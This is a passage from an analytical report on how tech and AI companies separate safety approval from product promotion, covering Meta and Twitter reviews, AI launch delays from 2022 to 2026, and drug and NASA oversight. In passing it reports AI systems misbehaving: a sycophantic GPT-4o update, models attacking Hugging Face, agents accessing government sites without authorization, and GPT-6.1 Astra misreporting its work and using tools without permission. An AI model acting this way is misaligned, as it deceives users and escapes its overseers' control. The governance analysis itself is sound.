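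Other documents describe similar pressure. The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules* quotes a September 2020 memo that said some directors wanted to "formally exclude political considerations" from decisions. A document examined by Gizmodo suggests that the public relations department and the news feed's policy team stopped a fix for highly partisan content because they expected accusations of bias. A former member of Facebook's Integrity Team, which worked on safety and trust, summed up the company's view of Republicans as "Tell them 'yes' or they will hurt us" in a *Washington Post* report republished by the Anchorage Daily News (2020).

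Facebook denied that politics in Washington determined which posts it removed or which products it launched, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook staff complained for years about their lobbyists’ power*. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2021), Facebook said that performance ratings for staff who develop its apps did not depend on any single metric. It said it would not consider a team successful if a change raised engagement but also increased problematic content.

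The memos are good evidence that policy staff took part in these decisions and sometimes changed them. Several people with different jobs described the same mechanism, and Facebook's spokesman partly confirmed it for India. But the memos are poor evidence of how often it happened, because Cunningham chose cases that supported his argument, and nobody has published a full list of the reviews policy staff took part in, including those where they said nothing or gave useful advice.

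### Meta's reviews since 2025

Product reviews at Meta have changed more than the policy organization has. Until 2025, human reviewers assessed nearly all new features for risks to privacy, children and the quality of information, and a product team could not launch a feature to billions of users without their approval. Internal documents obtained by Allyn and Bond (2025) for *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* show that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

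Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then checks for itself that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping human experts for new and complex ones, and auditing the system's decisions. But the documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to prioritize privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how fast they launch.

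Product teams could slant their answers to Meta's questionnaire, like the loan officers in Berg's study who altered applications to avoid a risk manager. Meta's audits will catch this only if the auditors can see more than those answers. Automation does have one advantage, because a human reviewer has a career to protect and needs the product team's goodwill. But the person who sets the software's criteria could come under the same pressure.

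In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. An internal memo quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* said that because of better automation "we don't need as many roles". Fewer reviewers may be enough if the automation is accurate, but the cuts would make it harder for Meta to return to human review if it isn't.

Bickert announced in March 2026 that she would leave Meta to teach at Harvard Law School. She was to plan the handover with Kevin Martin, who oversees the global policy team, according to Reuters' *Meta's longtime content policy chief Bickert leaving to teach at Harvard* (2026). That suggests the same leadership still oversaw content rules and government relations more than five years after the memos.

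Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, will leave in 2027. Allen (2026), in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*, reported that Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, would take over external affairs and that C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer, would gain some policy duties. Allen did not say who will be responsible for the content rules. If Mahoney gets them, they will be further from lobbying, though a company's top lawyer also has to defend it. If Powell McCormick gets them, they will be overseen by someone who also manages Meta's relations with governments and helps build the computing infrastructure for its AI models.

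In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general that its apps harmed young people, while denying the allegations. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), an independent auditor acceptable to both sides will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

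This auditor will have more access than most outside evaluators of AI models get, but will check only whether Meta keeps the promises in the settlement. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of trust and safety professionals, also pointed out that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Users would then be unable to see what the auditor found.

### How separate the jobs were at Twitter

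A Facebook employee wrote in a comment on Cunningham's memo that Twitter kept public policy and content policy in different reporting lines. Roth's testimony partly supports this. He told Congress that Twitter's government relations staff, who answered emails from campaigns and members of Congress, had no authority over how the company enforced its rules.

However, the two reporting lines met below the chief executive. Gadde told the same hearing that when she was Twitter's chief legal officer, trust and safety and public policy both reported to her, along with three other teams (*Written Statement of Vijaya Gadde*, 2023). She was also responsible for helping to meet corporate goals.

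One executive therefore oversaw both jobs at each company, and the companies differed more clearly in who took part in decisions. Facebook invited its policy staff into the reviews, while Twitter says it kept its own out. An AI company could copy Twitter's arrangement fairly easily, since it needs no new executive, but the evidence that it worked comes mainly from people defending their own record. The arrangement also would not stop a shared boss from passing on pressure privately.

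Commercial interests sometimes favoured stricter moderation. Gadde said that Twitter's work on healthier conversation, a priority for its chief executive from 2015, was based on customer research, advertisers' feedback and falling revenue. Roth said the company's research had found that users and advertisers were leaving because of its approach to moderation, though other users left because they thought Twitter censored too much. A safety team has an easier job when customers can see the problem themselves. Advertisers notice abuse next to their adverts, but few buyers of an AI model could tell whether it would help someone make a weapon.

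### The launch of Twitter Blue

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and wanted to sell the blue check mark, which had shown that an account was genuine. According to The New York Times (2024), he gave product manager Esther Crawford ten days to relaunch the Blue subscription or risk being fired.

On 1 November the trust and safety team circulated a seven-page list of recommendations. As Platformer's *Elon only trusts Elon* reported, the team gave its highest risk rating to scammers buying check marks and to people impersonating world leaders, brands and election officials. It also warned that Twitter had no automated way to remove check marks. Musk was then considering charging $99 a year. He later chose $8 a month, so a prankster would pay $8 upfront rather than $99.

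The team presented the list to Crawford, and Musk received a briefing. Crawford seemed sympathetic, but she declined to adopt anything that would delay the launch. The team did persuade the company to give some well-known accounts a separate "official" badge. Twitter launched Blue on 9 November. Impersonators quickly appeared, and Musk halted sign-ups the next evening. One account with a check mark posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Twitter took six hours to remove the post, and Eli Lilly paused its advertising.

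This override was unusually easy to judge afterwards because the team had warned of the main danger and it happened within hours. Under the threshold model, Crawford faced a large personal loss for delaying and no obvious penalty for harm. The team would probably have needed a veto for its warning to change the outcome.

Sworn testimony suggests that the wider review process had also broken down. In a government court filing quoted by Fortune (2023), Lea Kissner, Twitter's former security chief, said that controls including product launch reviews had been "effectively dismantled". Kissner also said Musk's staff had launched Blue too quickly for the usual security and privacy review. ASIS International reports that Twitter had laid off its risk evaluation team.

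The government submitted the filing in a lawsuit in which X Corp., as the company became, asked a court to end its 2011 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. X Corp. accused the agency of using the agreement as "a license for invasive scrutiny", according to CyberScoop, and of deciding the outcome of its investigation in advance. The dispute is a reason to be cautious about the government's summary of the evidence, but it doesn't contradict Kissner's account of the launch.

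### A safety chief who had to reassure advertisers

Roth gained a promotional role during these two weeks. He became one of the most visible executives under Musk and explained the company's changing policies in public, according to an article carried by the Indianapolis Business Journal. On the day Blue launched, he joined Musk on a public call meant to reassure advertisers, and he resigned the next day.

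Roth's second job, speaking for the company, did not stop his team from giving a blunt and unwelcome warning about Blue. It may even have helped, since a less prominent safety chief might not have got the list of risks in front of Musk at all. In the same article, a member of the team said that Roth had acted as its advocate and shield, and had seemed to be in Musk's good graces.

However, Roth's public reassurances could have led advertisers to think the company listened to its safety staff more than it did. An AI company's customers could make the same mistake when a respected safety lead presents a model that the lead had wanted to hold back. Two chaotic weeks are too short to show how a promotional role affects judgement over time, and Roth later recalled being unsure whether he even reported to Musk (Poynter, 2023).

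Advertisers put more pressure on Musk than the safety team could. GroupM, the world's largest buyer of advertising, rated Twitter a high-risk place to advertise after several senior staff left. Before it would improve the rating, it wanted Twitter to rebuild its senior staff in security, privacy, and trust and safety, and to set up internal checks and balances. Large business customers could make similar demands of an AI company, but they would have to care about dangers that mostly affect other people.

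### Ethics staff who have to persuade

Many companies also employ people to raise ethical concerns about AI products but give them no power to block a launch. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied these "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, partly through interviews. They found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that talented people can be trusted to make the right choices, that technology can solve most problems, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. An objection that fits these beliefs, such as one that comes with a technical fix, is easier to make than one that would require the company to give up a product.

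*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with about two dozen people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They struggled to get attention because their companies were organized around launches. They also found ethics hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized groups.

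Trust and safety employees have to persuade product teams to be cautious, which is almost the opposite of promoting a product. Having to persuade them could still raise the level of risk at which these employees try to block a launch. Someone who has no veto and needs the team to invite them back has a reason to ask for small changes and save serious objections for the worst cases. To an outsider, this would look much like the behavior of a gatekeeper who had come to favor the product. The power to block launches would make these employees less dependent on product teams' goodwill, but the teams might then tell them less.

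Both studies have small samples, and people with a grievance may be more willing to give interviews. Neither measured how many launches a more powerful reviewer would have stopped. They also cover ethics staff in general, who often have less standing than the teams that test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

### When blocking is the mistake

Much of this criticism assumes that companies restrict too little. But in January 2025, when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, Kaplan said in a statement quoted by Tech Policy Press that "mission creep" had made the rules too restrictive and too prone to over-enforcement. If he was right, a policy executive who resisted a removal may have been correcting the moderators' mistake.

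Twitter made its best-known error of this kind in October 2020, when it blocked links to *New York Post* stories about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate, because the material looked as if it might have been hacked. Roth testified that he had recommended only that Twitter's algorithms stop promoting the stories. The company admitted its mistake within 24 hours. Roth said it had wanted to avoid a repeat of 2016, when critics blamed Twitter for missing Russian interference in the presidential election.

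In this case, company leaders were stricter than their gatekeeper, plausibly because they feared for the company's reputation. At the same 2023 hearing, Anika Collier Navaroli, who had worked on Twitter's decisions around the attack on the US Capitol, criticized the company's "failure to act before January 6th" (*Written Testimony of Anika Collier Navaroli*, 2023). Twitter could thus block too much in one case and too little in another within three months, so a count of its removals would not show which way it tended to err.

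Trust and safety teams can measure how often they wrongly remove posts and how often they wrongly leave them up by having new reviewers recheck a sample of each. AI companies have too few launches to do this. If a model causes harm, they may learn that they should have blocked it, but they will seldom learn that they blocked one needlessly unless a rival releases something similar and nothing goes wrong.

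## AI launches that were delayed, limited or cleared over objections

The table covers eight AI release decisions since 2022 in which a safety concern later became public. Companies went ahead with the first three releases and delayed, restricted or cancelled the other five.

| Model | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4, India test, 2022 | OpenAI employees, afterwards | Microsoft | None |
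| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Members of OpenAI's safety team | OpenAI's leaders | None |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | OpenAI, no individual named | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Frontier Red Team | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Ten days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's testers | Anthropic, no individual named | About two months until a safer version |
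| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's evaluators and experts | OpenAI, no individual named | Just under four weeks from the announcement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI, no individual named | Release cancelled |
| Anthropic's next models, November 2026 | Unclear | Announced by the chief executive | Began by 30 November |

### Launches that went ahead

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to approve such releases, but it had not reviewed this one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the breach to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and said the board approved them afterward.

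Nobody consulted the board, so there was no decision to override. The company selling the product also controlled when the board would see it. More independent members would have helped only if they could also find out about tests that nobody had submitted.

OpenAI consulted its gatekeepers about GPT-4o but gave them little time. Three people told the Washington Post, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May 2024 and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

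A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team said one week had been enough to finish the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". In April he had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also booked evaluators in several cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results.

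The fallback plan made it easier to block the newest version, because OpenAI could still go ahead with its launch. But it also committed the company, before the results were in, to launching something. Murati, one of the people who had agreed the terms for blocking GPT-4o, also promoted it, presenting it to the public on 13 May.

The critics objected to how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, not to the results, and employees had expected the model to pass. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The case is good evidence that a launch date can reduce the time for an assessment, since the testing team's own representative confirmed it, but it gives little reason to think GPT-4o was too dangerous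 to release.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that automated tests had gone well and a small group of users had liked the new version, but some expert testers had thought it felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

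People tend to enjoy flattery, so the model's flattery probably improved the results OpenAI was relying on. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured flattery. The American bank that added sales to its loan officers' jobs likewise came to trust hard facts over the officers' impressions.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and users liked the model. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. These changes will help only if whoever weighs the testers' impressions against the quantitative results does not have a strong stake in launching.

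### Ten days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, five members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team were at a conference in California when they received results from a controlled trial suggesting that an upcoming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. They studied the results for hours at their hotel but still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic held the release for ten days, according to a TIME investigation summarized by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya.

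According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the Red Team wrote a report on the model's abilities, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticized it. The first results were hard to interpret, so the two teams did several more rounds of review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided that the company's existing level of protection was enough, though Anthropic saw a substantial chance that its next model would need more.

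In the trial, the model gave people some help with tasks that stood in for weapons work. However, according to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, the plans novices produced with its help still contained critical mistakes.

The Red Team had a duty to publicize its findings, yet it still raised an alarm that delayed a launch. A promotional role therefore doesn't always stop a gatekeeper from slowing a release. But the stress-testing team, which had no known publicity duty, was also pressing for answers, so the Red Team may not have been solely responsible for the delay. It's also unclear whether a team without public duties would have asked for a longer delay or stronger protections.

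### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was worried about Claude Mythos Preview during training. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking whether a model might act against its developers' intentions before letting staff use it widely. Staff got access on 24 February 2026 and then found that the model could, on its own, discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In April, Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for cyber defence.

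Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks covered by its scaling policy remained low, so a gatekeeper applying only the written rules could have approved a general release. Leaders who also promote the company chose to be stricter than the rules required. Anthropic acknowledged, though, that late in testing it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

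In June Anthropic released a safer version to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release, so someone with a product to sell was presenting caution as one of its merits.

### OpenAI's pause on Astra

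The OpenAI pause that became public in August 2026 applied to training as well as launch. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning (a trial-and-error stage of training) for two weeks while it made its systems more secure.

A second problem emerged on the night of 6 August, when tests and expert assessments suggested that Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in the company's framework. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it would pause any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A model that can break into other computers is dangerous before any customer has used it, so a gatekeeper who reviews only launches would act too late.

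OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

OpenAI also changed the burden of proof for work in progress. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

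OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) but judged its safeguards good enough for release. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a task, OpenAI's previous model tried to attack them 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, up from 59%.

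The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, just under four weeks after OpenAI announced the problem. The delay could be longer or shorter than this, depending on when OpenAI had originally planned to launch. The Japanese site ITmedia NEWS (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the model first to some organizations and planned to release its advanced hacking functions in stages.

OpenAI did not name the person who decided to hold Astra back. Under its framework, the decision belongs to chief executive Sam Altman or a delegate. Altman explained the block and reassured customers in the same post on 7 August. He wrote that the company needed "a little longer" to release Astra safely, "but hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

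OpenAI had reasons besides the test results to be cautious. Several senior safety staff had recently left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without a pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework whose top threshold Astra had just reached. Clinical researchers try to avoid this by agreeing on the rules before anyone has seen results.

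### The releases that did not follow

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due by October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks. But in internal testing, researchers found that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

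The Associated Press described this as a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI would drop the model and work on the safety of later ones. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain was speaking for the company as well as overseeing its safety work, but the two jobs did not conflict here because the news was that OpenAI had been careful. They would conflict if she had to defend a launch she had opposed.

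The timing was awkward for anyone promoting OpenAI, since Altman was due to open its developer conference the next day. But OpenAI was also under strong pressure to be cautious. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump at the White House.

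Anthropic resisted a similar step for longer. In August it argued that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, Axios reported. On 30 November Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was also delaying the training of its latest model.

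### Whether danger warnings are advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells people that the model is powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might misuse it. Critics including the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused it of spreading hype and fear. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller versions.

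Critics can also point to two recent events. Two days after confirming Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI introduced it as the world's most intelligent and aligned model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). "Aligned" means that a model does what its developers intend, so OpenAI was using a safety finding to promote the model. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its November pause.

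The companies reply that they are being open about real dangers. OpenAI wrote that it disclosed Astra's possible rating because the public and security specialists needed to know. It also accepted that its safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work, including cyber defence. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because software companies needed time to prepare. Willison (2026), an independent developer, found this argument persuasive in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

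When a company holds back an AI model and warns that it is dangerous, the delay is convincing evidence of sincerity only if it costs more than the publicity is worth. Suppose the publicity is worth $20 million. If the delay costs $10 million, even a company that saw no danger would gain by announcing one. If the delay costs $50 million, it makes sense only for a company that expects to avoid more than $30 million in harm.

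The rise in Anthropic's share price does not show whether the warning was sincere. Investors may have liked the publicity, or they may have thought the pause would prevent an expensive disaster. Amodei's essay also called for new rules on AI, which could have affected the price.

The content of a warning is more informative. Mythos Preview and Astra were dangerous because they were good at hacking, an ability that security companies want to buy. GPT-6.1 Astra was dangerous partly because it misled users about its own work, which is hard to present as a strength. Cancelling that launch is the hardest of these decisions to explain as advertising, although Jain used the occasion to say that OpenAI had "an extremely high bar" for safety.

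A warning that hurts the company that issues it can still be mistaken, since the harm shows only that the company believes the warning. To be useful, a warning has to be accurate and give other people something to act on. Anthropic let its partners look for flaws, and software makers could check whether those flaws were real. OpenAI told software maintainers about two unknown flaws that Astra had found. Such warnings can be useful even when they are also good publicity. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, took the danger from Mythos Preview seriously in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. His optimistic scenario was a huge but finite number of flaws to fix, and his pessimistic one was that each new model would find kinds of flaws nobody had imagined.

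Publicity might make a gatekeeper who also promotes models more willing to block a launch over dangers that make the model sound impressive, and less willing to block one over defects that make it look unreliable. OpenAI's decision to release the flattering update fits this pattern, but its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does not.

### Why these cases cannot isolate a dual mandate

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both have a promotional role, so these cases include no decision-maker without one to compare them with. Altman led OpenAI both when it rushed the tests of GPT-4o and when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so his promotional role alone cannot explain why the two decisions differed.

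OpenAI moved safety staff under a research leader in July 2026, and over the next three months it held back Astra and cancelled Astra's successor. The timing alone doesn't show that less independence made the company more cautious, because the Hugging Face attack also happened in July and the models were becoming much better at hacking.

The decisions to go ahead date from 2022 to 2025, while four of the five blocks date from 2026. By then the dangers were easier to demonstrate, governments were paying more attention, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A share sale could make leaders more eager to launch or more afraid of a scandal. Competition could also lead a company to rush to keep up with a rival, or make it easier to pause when the rival is pausing too.

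Outsiders also learn about only some of the launches that are blocked or delayed. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes the extra rounds of review but not the ten-day delay. The delay became widely known about a year later through TIME's reporters, one of whom thanked Anthropic for its "willingness to provide deep access" (Booth, in *Behind my first TIME cover*). If the company had been less keen on publicity, the delay might have stayed secret. Other teams may have held up models for a week or sent them back for more training without outsiders noticing.

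A promotional role can affect which blocked launches become public. Suppose two safety teams each review 20 models and block four. One has a duty to publicize its work and announces three of the blocks, while the other announces one. The first team would look three times as strict to outsiders. It could also look less strict than the other team if it kept quiet about defects that would embarrass the company.

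A former employee disclosed the India test, anonymous sources described the rushed GPT-4o tests, and the testers' doubts about the flattering update became public only after it had visibly failed. When a gatekeeper objects and is overruled, and nothing goes wrong, people have little reason to talk about it. The share of known objections that companies overruled therefore doesn't show how often they overrule objections.

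## Ways to separate approval from promotion inside a firm

A company can use at least six measures to keep promotion from influencing its safety decisions. They range in strength from having one person sit out one decision to requiring a safety officer's signature for every launch. The measures address different reasons why gatekeepers block launches too rarely, and a determined manager can get around each of them.

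### Six measures, from mildest to strongest

Recusal means stepping out of a single decision. A safety lead who is due to present a model would leave its assessment to a colleague. This removes one favourable view from the decision and takes almost no effort. It does little if the colleague works for the safety lead, or if the safety lead has already chosen the tests. It also does little if people decide for themselves when to step aside, since the agents in Moore's valuation experiments badly underestimated their own bias. A written list of duties that trigger recusal would work better.

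Banning gatekeepers from selling and from appearing at launches is simpler than case-by-case recusal, because a safety lead who presents every model would have to sit out every decision. The ban addresses self-persuasion and stops gatekeepers from earning credit for a successful launch. It should cover drafting the launch talk as well as giving it, because composing the arguments seems to be part of how people persuade themselves. Companies can evade the ban by calling a sales call a technical briefing. They can also reward selling in performance reviews, as Morningstar did with its credit analysts.

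If a firm stops tying a gatekeeper's pay to launches, the gatekeeper gains less by approving them. In the earlier numerical example, a gain of $100,000 per launch raised the blocking threshold from 1% to 2%. If $60,000 of that gain was a bonus and the rest was reputation, ending the bonus would lower the threshold to 1.4%. But a manager can still reward launches through promotions and discretionary raises, and a gatekeeper who owns shares still benefits when a launch goes well.

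Giving gatekeepers their own boss and budget protects them from a superior who badly wants the launch. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) similarly advises companies to manage the testing of AI systems separately from their development. OpenAI moved away from such separation in July 2026. Even with separate management, the launch team may still control the schedule, and a separate budget does little for testers who have only a week, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o.

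If the board appoints the chief gatekeeper and only the board can remove them, blocking a launch is less likely to end that person's career. Similarly, under European Union banking law, a bank cannot remove its head of risk management without the approval of the directors who supervise management. A chief executive can get around such a rule by proposing only agreeable candidates or by reorganizing the department until the job has no power, so the board would also need to control the job's pay and duties.

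The last measure is a rule that no model is released without a gatekeeper's signed approval. This prevents the launch team from leaving the gatekeeper out, the way Microsoft left out the joint safety board before its test in India. Companies usually evade such a rule by calling the launch something else. Microsoft called its release in India a test, and OpenAI called the flattering version of GPT-4o an update. The rule therefore has to cover tests and updates, along with wide use inside the company. Managers can also press for the signature, as they did before Morton Thiokol signed its recommendation to launch Challenger.

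Companies should probably ban the people who approve launches from promotional work and launch bonuses before giving them a veto, even though the veto is the stronger measure. The bans are easier to adopt and make a later veto more trustworthy. A veto is less useful, and may do harm, when the person who holds it also promotes the model.

### Drug factories

American drug manufacturers already work under a rule that requires signed approval. eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs, as well as every procedure and specification that affects a drug's quality. Authority over procedures and specifications matters for AI because a gatekeeper who can reject a model but has no say over the tests depends on whoever designs them.

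According to *Pharmaceutical Quality Assurance*, a guide from the consultancy The FDA Group, the FDA normally expects the quality unit to stay independent of both manufacturing and product development. Under similar European rules, the heads of production and quality control "must be independent from each other" (European Commission, 2016). A Qualified Person with their own legal responsibilities must also certify each batch before the company can sell it. The European Commission's *Annex to the Guide to Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products* requires records that make it easy to tell who certified a batch. In the threshold model, a named signatory has more to lose from a bad approval than an anonymous committee member.

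These rules separate quality from production but not from sales. An AI company that copied them would separate its testers from the researchers who build the models, but could still have the testers promote those models on stage.

Drug companies sometimes break the rule. FDAnews reproduces an inspection finding that someone outside the quality unit had approved the manufacturing and quality control records for a batch of lidocaine cream and released the batch. The company's written procedure had left out the quality unit's power to approve and reject batches. An inspector could discover this by reading the company's files, but few outsiders have that kind of access to an AI company.

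A quality unit's job is also easier than an AI gatekeeper's. The unit compares each batch with an existing specification, while AI gatekeepers often have to work out what a test result means, and rejecting one batch of cream rarely threatens the year's revenue.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA tried to give its engineers a similar independence after it lost a second shuttle. Foam from the fuel tank damaged Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the chair of the mission management team had asked about the foam mainly to learn what it meant for the next flight. It also found that NASA's safety staff got their funding from the programmes they were supposed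 to check.

The Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority could waive a technical requirement. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA's eventual version is less separate. Engineers, safety specialists and medical staff who hold technical authority work alongside a project, but they have a different chain of command and the project does not fund them. When one of them disagrees with the project manager, the two take the dispute up both chains, level by level, as far as NASA's administrator. In the meantime the project manager may go ahead at risk, but the next level up has to know about it.

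The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued, among other things, that a delay would put more pressure on the schedule later. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections in writing but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

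A flight with a risk of several per cent would usually return safely, so this one's return doesn't show that Griffin was right. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, Thiokol's managers withdrew their engineers' objection, and the senior officials who approved the launch never heard of it. In 2006, by contrast, two senior people kept their objection, the administrator had to overrule them under his own name, and the public knew about the disagreement before the launch. The technical authority didn't stop the flight, but it made clear who had accepted the risk and why.

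### Three lines of defence

Many large companies outside the drug and space industries use a looser arrangement called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out who would belong to each line at an AI developer.

| Line | Job | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Build products and manage their risks | Research and product leads, up to the chief technology or scientific officer |
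| Second | Help the first line and challenge it | Risk, legal and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer |
| Third | Check independently whether the other lines work | Internal auditors, who report to the board |

A company could put all three lines in place without giving anyone the power to block a launch. Schuett counts legal and compliance staff in the second line only if they advise and cannot make decisions, so a safety officer who must sign every launch does not fit the model neatly.

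Internal audit would be the most useful addition for separating approval from promotion. Auditors who report to the board could check whether gatekeepers had stayed out of promotional work and whether any launches had bypassed them. Schuett points out that outside directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them, so they need an ally inside the company. He also prefers internal auditors to outside ones as the main check, because outsiders may lack context and usually see the company at only one point in time.

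Companies have adopted the model far more widely than researchers have tested it. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% said their organization used it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covered only internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. This finding concerns perceived risk and does not show that accidents fell.

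Critics of the model describe problems that would also apply at AI companies. Risk staff can adopt the attitudes of the profit-earning staff they work closely with. They may lack the expertise to challenge a product team, or not notice that they see only what the team chooses to show them. When several groups share responsibility, each may assume that another has dealt with the danger. Schuett accepts these as real shortcomings but does not think they call the whole model into question.

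### What AI companies have agreed to do

In September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

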